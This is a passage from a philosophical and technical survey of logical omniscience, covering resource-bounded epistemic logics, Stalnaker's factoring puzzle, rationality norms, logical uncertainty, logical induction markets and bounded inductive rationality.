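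In Solaki's example, Alice knows that if a card has an even number on one side, it is red on the other. She sees an 8 on one card and brown on another. She can conclude by modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and P to Q) that the first card is red on the back. She can also conclude by modus tollens (from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P") that the second card does not have an even number. Before she makes this second inference, Alice may still consider possible a world in which the brown card has an even number. The inference eliminates that world because it is inconsistent with her rule.

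Solaki cites evidence that people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens. Suppose modus tollens takes two units of time and modus ponens takes one. Alice can work out both cards in three units, but in two she can work out either card but not both, although she knows the same facts and has the same rules. In the standard model, she would know both conclusions before she started.

This satisfies both of Rasmussen's demands. Alice does not know a conclusion until she has drawn it, so her knowledge is not closed under any rule. But she can draw any easy conclusion within her capacity. Chains of easy steps no longer lead to omniscience, because the effort of each step adds up and a long enough proof exceeds her capacity.

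Rasmussen's logic expresses a similar idea in axioms. If an agent knows P and "if P then Q", it can come to know Q by applying modus ponens, which takes a stated amount of effort. An earlier logic by Duc could express only what is true "after some reasoning", not how much effort the reasoning takes. It can represent an agent that would eventually reach every logical truth, but it does not distinguish a conclusion one step away from one a trillion steps away.

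However, neither Solaki nor Rasmussen solves the problem that Dennett's robot R1D1 faced. Their logics can represent an agent that spends its capacity on useless deductions, but they do not specify which step it should take next. Rasmussen also assumes that the agent forgets nothing and that the facts stay the same while it thinks, but a time bomb in the room could go off before it finishes.

### Stalnaker's puzzle

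Stalnaker describes a person who can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but cannot name the prime factors of 1591. This example is a problem even for logics that count the resources each step uses. In the passage that Aaronson quotes, Stalnaker argues that the two answers have the same content, even on a very fine-grained notion of content. Possible worlds cannot be used to distinguish the answers, because both are true in every possible world.

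Suppose that an agent counts as knowing whatever it can produce with some limited amount of work, and that the limit falls between these two tasks. Judging by the first question, the person knows the prime factors of 1591, but judging by the second, they don't. It is not enough to say that they know the answer to one question and not the other, because Stalnaker wants to use a person's ability to answer questions to find out what they know when nobody is asking.

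Adding up the effort that inferences take does not settle whether an agent knows what it has not worked out. Multiplying 43 by 37 takes only a few steps, so an agent with a small capacity can derive the sentence that gives the factors of 1591. The hard part is finding out that these are the two numbers to multiply. If P and NP differ, the same gap between checking an answer and finding one separates them.

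One response is to treat what a person knows as several bodies of information rather than one. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop this idea, which goes back to Stalnaker and David Lewis. They represent one state of mind by several sets of degrees of belief, each for a different kind of choice. As the agent's attention shifts, new batches of "obvious" logical information become available to it. On this view, the person may have the factorisation available for checking a product but not for naming factors. This describes the puzzle well but does not explain why the information is available for one task and not the other.

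Another response is to distinguish between sentences that are true in the same worlds. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) do this by giving each sentence a topic as well as truth conditions, so that two such sentences can differ in content. This helps when a consequence brings in a subject the agent has never thought about. It probably helps less here, because both answers are about the same three numbers.

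The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in 2026 that a realistic model should not assume that an agent can instantly access all its information and, ideally, should not assume anything about how the agent's mind stores it. He thought it was not obvious that such a model was possible, because what an agent can access may depend on details of its mind that follow no simple pattern.

### Knowing as having a fast method

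Aaronson replies to Stalnaker by suggesting that much ordinary knowledge consists of having a method for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable amount of time. People speak of knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, as well as of knowing particular facts. Someone who knows Spanish can handle an unlimited range of sentences, most of which they have never encountered.

The two questions about 1591 then belong to different families. "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" is a multiplication question, and people learn a fast method for those at school. "What are the prime factors of 1591?" is a factoring question, and nobody has found a fast method for factoring large numbers. A person can have the first method without the second, so they can know one answer and not the other without contradiction. Similarly, a four-year-old who has never heard of commutativity won't expect a stack of books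 to get taller when someone reorders it. The child can handle particular cases of x + y = y + x before understanding the general statement.

But this might only bring omniscience back in another form. If an agent knows how to compute two things efficiently, it presumably also knows how to compute their sum efficiently. Repeating rules like this one might seem to produce an agent that can compute anything. The computer scientist Alan Cobham had shown in 1965 that it need not. His axioms define a set of "efficiently computable" functions without mentioning a machine or a time limit. In the version that Aaronson gives, they work roughly as follows:

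- **Starting functions.** Addition, multiplication and a few simple operations on binary digits are efficiently computable. So is a "smash" function, which turns a number with n binary digits into one with about n² digits.
- **Combination.** If two functions are efficiently computable, so is the function that pairs their results, and so is the function that feeds the result of one into the other.
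- **Bounded recursion.** A procedure can apply an efficiently computable function over and over, as long as the function never makes its input longer. The number of rounds is about the number of binary digits in some other number that the procedure can already produce.

If the input has 100 binary digits, using the smash function once gives a number with about 10,000 digits, which allows about 10,000 rounds. Using it twice allows about 100 million rounds. Any one procedure can use the function only a fixed number of times, so the number of rounds can grow like n², n⁴ or n⁸ but never like 2ⁿ. The starting functions do not include exponentiation, because raising one 100-digit binary number to the power of another can give a result with more than 10³⁰ digits.

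Cobham proved that these axioms generate exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An agent that knew every method that follows from the axioms would still not know how to play perfect chess on boards of every size, because no polynomial-time method for that exists. It would not know how to factor either if there is no fast method for factoring, which most cryptographers assume but nobody has proved. Closing an agent's knowledge of methods under Cobham's axioms therefore does not make it omniscient, unlike closing its knowledge of facts under simple rules of inference.

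The axioms may seem circular, since the smash function and the ban on lengthening the input look designed to produce polynomial time. Aaronson concedes that the axioms build the idea in to some extent. In the 1990s Daniel Leivant, and separately Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook, found more natural logical definitions of the same functions.

One of Aaronson's three objections to his own proposal is that an agent seems unable to learn a new method if it already knows how to compute everything that can be computed in polynomial time. He answers that an agent may be able to carry out a procedure without knowing the procedure, or without knowing what it is good for. That answer requires a further account of how agents know methods, and the problem of omniscience could return in that account. He still counts the proposal as progress because it explains some failures to know an answer by the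 lack of a fast method.

It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs both to the family "Is this large number composite?", which people find very hard, and to the family "Is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find trivial. Whether someone knows the answer depends on whether they notice the last digit. So an agent needs a fast method and also has to recognise that it applies to the question. This is a serious gap, since R1 likewise had the principle it needed but never applied it to the bomb.

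The last objection, a familiar one, is that growth rates do not strictly determine how hard a single question is. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is a constant, Cobham's axioms imply that an agent would know how to play perfectly. Aaronson again appeals to practical experience, but the objection also applies to Stalnaker's own example, 1591. Someone who divides 1591 by each prime in turn will reach its factor 37, the twelfth prime, within a few minutes. The lack of a fast general method explains why people cannot factor numbers with hundreds of digits, but it can hardly be the whole reason they get stuck on 1591.

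Aaronson doubts whether a fully satisfying account of logical omniscience is possible, and he does not claim to have solved the problem. He compares his answer to a limiting case in physics. It works when questions can grow without bound, and it may be a starting point for understanding other cases.

### Is omniscience a rational ideal?

Nobody has worked out everything that follows from what they know, but perhaps a perfectly rational person would have. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, discusses an example that the philosopher David Christensen used to defend this view. Kelly and Cherry both believe that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly also believes that she is near one, while Cherry has no idea where Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry merely lacks a fact, so she has done nothing irrational, but Kelly has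 made a bad mistake because her own beliefs imply that she is in danger.

The example is a reply to people who think demanding knowledge of all logical consequences is as absurd as demanding knowledge of all facts. Christensen also uses it to support logical omniscience as an ideal. If every failure to draw a simple conclusion, like Kelly's, is a failure of rationality, then a perfectly rational person would draw every simple conclusion from what they know, every simple conclusion from those, and so on. In first-order logic, a chain of simple steps leads to every consequence, so this person would be logically omniscient. The compromise with impossible worlds failed because of the same chain of simple steps.

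Opponents often appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody can be required to do what they cannot do. Solaki gives this as a reason for building facts about human reasoning into a theory of how people should reason. Christensen's best reply is that an ideal does not have to be achievable. No human can play perfect chess. Calling Garry Kasparov a bad player for that reason would be odd, but we can naturally say that he falls short of ideal play. In the same way, we can call omniscience ideal without blaming anyone for lacking it.

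Dogramaci answers that "ideal" has two meanings. A theory can idealise by ignoring limits on time and memory, as a physics problem ignores friction. That makes the theory easier to work with but does not show that its stranger results are true of rationality. "Ideal" can also describe someone who follows every norm of rationality perfectly. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person would have unlimited memory or speed, because "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality. He admits that he has no independent argument for this and relies on what people ordinarily mean by "rational", so a defender of omniscience who understands the word differently will not be persuaded.

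He also thinks the comparison with chess fails, because a chess player has to move on every turn, while a believer can have no opinion about most things. This seems right for idle questions but is less convincing when an agent has to act. Savage's gambler had to bet on some digit of π, and R1 had to either pull out the wagon or leave it where it was.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak proposed a weaker standard than omniscience, which requires an agent to make some, but not all, of the inferences that are appropriate for it. Solaki explains that Cherniak wanted a theory of "feasible inferences" that would order inferences by difficulty and so explain which ones a reasonable agent leaves out. The standard does demand something, since an agent that made no inferences would hardly count as reasoning. But "some" is vague, and Cherniak's condition does not by itself explain why one missed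 inference can matter so much. Kelly may have made hundreds of other sensible inferences on the morning she ignored the bear.

Gilbert Harman's advice in *Change in View* (1986) gives a better explanation. Harman argued that people should not clutter their minds with useless conclusions. Someone who knows that birds fly gains nothing by also concluding that either birds fly or the moon is made of cheese. But he added an exception that readers often forget. He held that people should believe a claim if they recognise that it follows from their beliefs and they are, or ought to be, interested in it. Dogramaci extends the exception to simple consequences of what a person knows. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the conclusion follows in one step from what she knows, so she should have drawn it.

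This proposal rejects the first premise of the argument from simple steps, because it requires only those simple inferences that lead to something the person is or should be interested in. Dennett's robots fit the proposal well. R1 should have been interested in whether the bomb would come out with the battery, so its failure resembles Kelly's, whereas R1D1's proof that the walls would stay the same colour was clutter.

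A defender of omniscience can reply with a conclusion that someone does care about. A mathematician before 1994 might have been very interested in whether Fermat's last theorem was true. If she should have been interested in the theorem, perhaps she should also have been interested in each step towards it, and then the chain starts again. Dogramaci's answer depends on what the mathematician was in a position to know. The theorem was not a simple consequence of anything she knew, and without a proof she could not tell which simple steps led towards it. Someone reading a finished proof differs because each step comes to their attention in turn. This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on "simple" and "ought to be interested". Dogramaci leaves the first undefined, apart from examples such as a single use of modus ponens, and allows more than one reading of the second.

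Declan Smithies defends omniscience in another way, arguing that everyone has justification to believe every logical truth because logical facts justify themselves, independently of experience. An ideally rational person would believe everything they have justification to believe, and so would believe every logical truth. Dogramaci leaves the first claim open but rejects the second, because having good enough grounds for a belief permits a person to hold it without requiring them to. People walking down a street could form thousands of well-founded beliefs about the paving stones, and nobody thinks they are irrational for not doing so.

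One difficulty with clutter avoidance is that it makes what a person ought to believe depend partly on what they care about. Another is that Jane Friedman has drawn surprisingly far-reaching implications from it, which Dogramaci acknowledges but does not try to answer. Even so, his side has the stronger case on what a limited agent should do. If omniscience were the goal, an agent would get closer to it by adding any valid conclusion. R1D1's deductions would then have counted as good progress, even though the bomb went off while it was making them. Christensen's ideal may still be useful as a standard for judging a finished set of beliefs, but it gives no reason to prefer the deduction about the bomb to one about the walls.

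Dogramaci therefore suggests that the basic norms of rationality apply to reasoning, and that any norms for finished sets of beliefs follow from them. In one of his examples, slightly simplified, a person who is considering P and Q must infer Q from P if they rationally believe P, can know that Q follows from P, and have no reason to disbelieve Q. Like Solaki and Rasmussen, he treats the individual step as basic, rather than the complete set of consequences. But the norm applies only to someone who can already know that Q follows. It does not settle how long someone without a proof should look for one, or how confident they should be in the meantime.

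## How should an agent bet on a consequence it has not computed?

An agent without a proof may still have to bet on the answer. Savage's gambler has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes that digit, and the gambler is unsure of it only because the calculation is too long. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim that the agent's knowledge settles but the agent has not worked out. Under the axioms of probability, the correct digit has probability 1 and the other nine have probability 0. Yet one in ten for each digit looks sensible, and most people would distrust someone who was nearly sure of a 9 and could not say why.

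### Who can profit from incoherent odds?

An agent's probability for a digit it has not computed can be interpreted as a betting price. If its probability for a 7 is 0.1, it will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that this interpretation works as well for unproven mathematical claims as for physical events. MacFie limits it to questions that a computation can settle, because otherwise nobody could tell who had won the bet.

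The gambler's ten prices are consistent with each other, since exactly one ticket will pay and the prices add up to $1. They still violate the axioms, because the true digit follows from what the gambler already knows. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the axioms require an agent to be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

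In the classic defence of the axioms, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts at its own prices and that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the digit is a 4. A bookmaker who knows this can buy the ticket on 4 from the agent for 10 cents and collect $1. The digit could not have been anything else, so the agent was certain to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every Dutch book.

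A bookmaker who also has to compute the digit is in a much weaker position. Buying all ten tickets costs $1 and returns $1, and buying one at random gains nothing on average. Even if each ticket cost $1 and paid $10, a bookmaker who spent $12 computing the digit would make $9 on the winning ticket and lose $3 overall. But the computation would be profitable if the stakes were a thousand times as large, and a bookmaker with a table of digits would not need it.

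Suppose an agent gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.15. A bookmaker who knows nothing about π can sell this agent all ten tickets for $1.50 and will have to pay back only $1. The bookmaker can find this mistake with a little addition, but would need to know a remote digit of π to find the gambler's. An agent with limited computation therefore has good reason to remove the incoherence that others can easily exploit, and can leave some of the rest.

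That still does not explain why one in ten is better than some other probability. MacFie points out that we cannot show this with a single question, because the best program for any one digit just prints the correct digit without calculating anything. Only a method for answering a whole class of questions can be better or worse in an interesting way.

One measure of a stated probability's accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better. Suppose an agent has to judge many claims such as "this remote digit is a 7", and about a tenth of them are true. If it always states 0.1, its average score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Always stating 0 or always stating 0.2 gives 0.1, and always stating 0.5 gives 0.25. So 0.1 is the best constant answer, and an agent can improve on it only by working out which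 claims are more likely to be true.

The result depends on which questions the agent expects. MacFie notes that if an opponent picks the questions and the agent cannot solve them all, the safest policy is to state a probability of 0.5 every time, which is useless. He therefore averages over the questions that come up in practice. The choice of class also makes the result somewhat subjective, because the same claim, such as "432,150 is composite", can belong to an easy class or a hard one.

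### Probabilities that change by thinking

The British statistician I. J. Good discussed the conflict between logic and sensible odds in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone. A chess player might start with a probability of 0.5 that White is winning and reach 0.9 after ten minutes of thought, although the position has not changed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who wrote that such time-limited estimates cannot obey the standard axioms. Obeying them would take more computation than the player has time for.

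Dynamic probability names these estimates but does not determine what they should be at any moment. *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, by Skipper and Bjerring, describes and criticises a proposal from Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). Hacking called a claim personally possible for an agent if the agent does not know it to be false. A personally entails B if the agent knows that "A and not B" is false. He applied the probability axioms only to personal entailments. Every digit is personally possible for Savage's gambler, so odds of one in ten break no rule.

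But Hacking set no minimum for what an agent must notice. On his view, someone who believes P and "if P then Q" can fail to infer Q without being at fault, however obvious Q is. Hacking suggested that agents could still be at fault if they lost money to a bookmaker of equal knowledge. Eells replied that such a bookmaker would overlook the same incoherence as the agent. On this test, the agent with ten prices of 15 cents does nothing wrong as long as neither the agent nor the bookmaker adds them up.

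The philosopher Daniel Garber tried in 1983 to restrict the language instead. The agent assigns probabilities only to the sentences that matter to its current problem, and treats "A entails B" as a simple sentence that can have any probability. A physicist can then be unsure whether a theory implies a certain observation, discover that it does, and update on this as if it were evidence. Haim Gaifman's local probabilities (2004) are a related proposal for arithmetic, in which a probability function covers a limited set of sentences at a time.

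Eells objected to Garber that even a small language contains extremely complicated logical truths, and that the agent still has to be certain of all of them. It would have to see at once, for example, that the pigeonhole beliefs cannot all be true. Skipper and Bjerring add that a restricted language is the wrong diagnosis. In their view, people fall short of omniscience because their resources for reasoning are limited, whatever language they use.

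Their own theory limits the agent to n inference steps. They spread the agent's probability over worlds, some of which may be impossible, and its confidence in a claim is the total probability of the worlds where the claim is true. They put no logical demands on the impossible worlds, because requiring those worlds to obey even easy rules would make the agent logically omniscient again. (Skipper is the Rasmussen whose logic assigns an effort to each inference.)

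Suppose an agent gives probability 0.8 to worlds that contain both "if the key is in the drawer, the drawer is locked" and "the drawer is not locked". Half of that probability belongs to worlds that also contain "the key is not in the drawer", and no other world contains that sentence, so the agent's confidence in it is 0.4. The agent then applies modus tollens once, which adds the conclusion to every world that contains both premises and lacks it. The probabilities of the worlds stay the same, so the agent's confidence that the key is not in the drawer rises to 0.8 with no new evidence.

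Skipper and Bjerring prove that this holds generally. If B follows from A in n steps, an agent with confidence x in A can reach a confidence of at least x in B by some n-step reasoning. The agent can also become certain of any logical truth that it can prove in n steps. They have to change the usual definition of conditional probability, because "A and B" need not be true in an impossible world where A and B both are. Their version compares the worlds where A and B are both true with the worlds where B is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, still holds under this definition.

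Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes what an agent can infer but not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring answer that a formal theory should not demand particular inferences, for the same reason that Harman warned against cluttering the mind. This reply is fair for idle conclusions, but it does not help Savage's gambler, who has to name a price before being able to work out the proof. Until then, the theory allows any probability distribution over the ten digits, including one that puts 0.99 on 9 for no reason.

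### Logical induction: beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, constrain the prices themselves by specifying which bookmakers should be unable to beat them. On each day n, their reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover, which they call the deductive process, adds to a list of proven sentences. By day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

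A trader is a program that takes the day and the price history as input and computes how many shares to buy or sell. It must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit over time while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The limit on losses excludes traders that win by doubling their stake after every failure. A value is possible if it results from some way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems on the list so far.

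Suppose the market prices a conjecture at 40 cents and its negation also at 40 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 80 cents. In every possible case, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1, and the trader has gained 20 cents before anyone has proved or refuted the conjecture. If the market made mistakes like this forever, the trader's gains would have no limit.

A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market at the reasoner's prices. The criterion weakens the Dutch-book test by considering only bookmakers whose computing power is also limited, which is the kind of weakening Hacking and Eells had asked for.

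The digits of π show which mistakes the criterion rules out. Known methods compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so a trader has enough time to do it by day n. The market therefore has to get these digits right in the long run. The digit in position 2ⁿ is far harder, since known methods need exponentially many steps. Suppose the market keeps pricing "that digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader can sell a share, wait until the theorem prover settles it and then sell another. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, the trader gains 5 cents a share on average. The price has to approach 10 cents, provided no trader can find a pattern in the digits.

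### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can set prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, even though there are infinitely many such traders and they respond to the prices. Their algorithm simulates the traders, keeps each within a budget and combines them into a single large trader that would exploit the market if any one of them could. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

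Suppose one trader thinks a sentence is worth 70 cents and buys 100 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p. Another thinks it is worth 40 cents and buys 200 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. The algorithm sets the price at 50 cents, where the first trader buys 20 shares, the second sells 20, and their combined order is zero. If the combined trader wanted to buy at every price, the algorithm would raise the price to $1, where buying cannot bring a profit.

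With many sentences, the algorithm has to find all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, within the range from $0 to $1. If the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. The algorithm searches for a close enough approximation to those prices that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any possible case. Because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1, the trader's total gain always stays below $1.

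Continuity also allows the market to price sentences about its own prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, but if the price is 90 cents, the share is worth nothing. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents would leave no price at which the market could settle. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must trade nothing at some price in between, so a stable price exists. For a series of such sentences, one a day, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no trader can determine which side it is on.

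### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

A logical inductor has to recognize some theorems before they are proved. It can't just price every sentence at $0 until the theorem prover reaches it and then switch to $1, although that would get every theorem right in the end. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes out one sentence a day, and all of these sentences are theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's price on day n for the nth sentence approaches $1, even if the proofs take far longer than n days to appear.

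Like most of their proofs, this one uses a trader. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy again. Each round would earn at least 5 cents at a bounded risk, so the trader would exploit the market.

A program might take 2ⁿ steps on input n and always output 0, 1 or 2, which the theorem prover could establish case by case. On day 100, running it on input 100 would take about 10³⁰ steps. A logical inductor that has learned the pattern can assign a probability near 1 to the output being below 3 without running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after checking enough of them.

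Gödel suggested that the probability of a general claim about the digits of π could approach 1 as mathematicians checked more cases. The philosopher George Boolos asked how anyone would compute such a probability, and after how many cases it would exceed 0.999. A logical inductor partly answers him. It provides a way to compute prices that serve as probabilities, but its theorems give no bound on how long a price will take to pass a level such as 0.999.

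The price of each sentence settles, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, and the limiting price of a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute is strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor also comes to expect no change in its own prices on average, because if it expected a higher price tomorrow, traders would have reason to buy today.

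No program can compute the limiting prices to any desired accuracy. If one could, another program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in turn and accept each sentence or its negation, whichever it first found to have positive probability together with everything accepted so far. This would produce a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic that a program can list, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. By the same argument, no computable probabilities for the whole of arithmetic can obey the axioms of probability exactly, so an agent that has to compute its odds will always break the axioms somewhere.

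In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) find that the conflict between a rich language and accessible probabilities is widespread among inductive logics, which assign probabilities to sentences to analyse reasoning from evidence. If the language includes arithmetic, several natural proposals lead to probabilities that cannot be computed, or even defined by a formula of arithmetic. Weakening the requirements in the most natural way makes the probabilities definable but still not computable. A logical inductor stays computable because it outputs only its current prices, which need not be coherent.

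### Guarantees without a deadline

Most of these guarantees concern what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. A reasoner could price every digit of π at random for its first trillion days and still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore does not determine what Savage's gambler should pay for a ticket today.

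Their algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, because it searches for prices by trying one list after another. Even if whole cents were precise enough, 20 sentences would allow about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices, and the algorithm would have to check each list it tried against about a million combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues call the account theoretically interesting but impractical. *ARCHES* adds that the theory neither sets an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve nor estimates how much computation a given task will need.

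A logical inductor also does not choose what to reason about, and its prices alone do not determine what an agent should do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that maximising expected utility with the market's prices as probabilities fails because of claims about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. A bet on the result of an action pays out only if the agent takes that action. If the market wrongly prices an action as disastrous, the agent avoids it, no trader profits from the mistake, and the price can stay wrong.

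### When the agent is part of the problem

Omniscience is out of reach, and it can also be contradictory, as Oesterheld and colleagues show with a choice between two options. Option A pays 0.5 for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A when it faces this problem, and 0 if the program chooses B. Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows every logical consequence of its program and always takes the option it knows to be worth more. If it chooses A, it knows that B is worth 1, so it must choose B instead. If it chooses B, it knows that B is worth 0, so it must choose A instead.

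1. If the program will choose A, the agent knows this, so it knows that B is worth 1. It therefore chooses B.
2. If the program will choose B, the agent knows this, so it knows that B is worth 0. It therefore chooses A.

Each case leads to a contradiction, so no such agent exists, however fast its computer. This is a difficulty for Christensen's defence of omniscience as an ideal, because no agent could meet that ideal in this problem, even in principle.

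The example is artificial, as Oesterheld and colleagues say, but games between people or programs have the same features. Each player tries to predict the other, and one may gain by doing something the other did not predict. Some researchers have studied programs that read each other's code, such as FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that a FairBot with limited time may not find the proof, and that it has no way to act on strong but incomplete evidence. The survey presents logical induction as one way to supply the missing probabilities.

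The reflective oracle is another response to self-reference. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and it answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) combines this device with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that might have produced the data and favours short ones. No computer can fully carry out Solomonoff induction, so this work mainly concerns self-reference rather than limited computation.

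### Bounded inductive rationality: promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by the rewards it actually receives. In each round the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent did not take, so there is no need to determine what would have happened otherwise.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which here are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward for it. The set might contain every program that runs within some time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

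- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record on these tests, meaning the rewards received minus the rewards promised, has to fall without limit.

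An agent may thus ignore an attractive promise only if it keeps finding that the hypothesis does not deliver.

The main example is again π. In round t the agent can bet on the binary digit in position 2ᵗ, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 if it is 0, or it can take a sure payment. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. The promised reward of the hypothesis "take the sure payment" is exactly that payment, so an agent that follows it always receives what was promised. The hypothesis's record therefore never falls, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.6 in rounds where the sure payment is 0.6 and at least 0.3 in the others.

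Now suppose the agent also considers a hypothesis that always bets on π and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis bring 0.5 on average, so its record improves and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The same is true for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least 0.5 even when the sure payment is 0.3. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn an average of at least 0.55, which it can do only by taking the sure payment when it is 0.6 and betting on π when it is 0.3. Always betting on π would earn 0.5, and always taking the sure payment would earn 0.45.

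A hypothesis that predicted 0.9 for betting on π would lose about 0.4 on each test, which would bring its record to about −40 after 100 tests. The agent could then justifiably reject the hypothesis, provided it still tested it occasionally.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses its wealth and influence. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can be tested again, for example 1/(t × i²) in round t for the ith hypothesis on the list. For the first hypothesis, this adds up to about 14 over a million rounds, enough to cover about 36 losses of 0.4. The total grows without limit, but ever more slowly,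 so the agent loses less and less per round to bad advice.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If it had no more than they do, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a higher reward. The agent would then reject this hypothesis repeatedly without ever testing it, which violates the coverage condition. So the agent can be rational only relative to programs somewhat weaker than itself, just as the gambler's odds were safe only from bookmakers who could not compute the digit.

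Several guarantees follow from the two conditions. If a program within the agent's time limit can identify an option and a minimum reward that it gives whenever the agent takes it, the agent will receive at least that much on average. In the problem with options A and B, the agent learns to take the sure 0.5 almost every time. If no program within the time limit can distinguish an option's rewards from random ones, the agent will receive at least the average of those rewards.

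Choosing A scores badly under standard theories of learning, which measure regret, meaning how much more the agent could have earned by sticking to one option. Over 100 rounds of A, the agent earns 50, but B would supposedly have paid 100, so its regret is 50. If it alternates between A and B, it earns only 25, but either option alone would have brought 50, so its regret falls to 25. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore think it implausible that rationality requires low regret, since an agent may have to give up real rewards to achieve it. Randomising could keep regret low if the environment could not predict the random choices, but they do not think rationality should require randomising either.

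The same approach applies to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a small prize. A reliable predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expects the agent to take both. Agents of this kind learn to take only the closed box, because the hypothesis that recommends doing so predicts a large reward and the agent then receives it. Many decision theorists would object that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always adds the small prize. The theory cannot express this objection, because it assigns no value to actions the agent did not take.

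When two such agents play a game, they can learn almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure against the worst opponent. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each agent considers only its reward in the current round. But the theorem shows only that some pairs of agents learn such patterns. Other pairs that meet the same conditions may do much worse, so the theory does not predict that any given pair will cooperate.

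The theory shares the main weakness of logical induction, which is that an agent may behave badly for any finite number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and think no theory could set the odds for a bet on a single open problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. MacFie's point about single questions supports this view. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" already gives the right answer to Goldbach's conjecture, if there is one.

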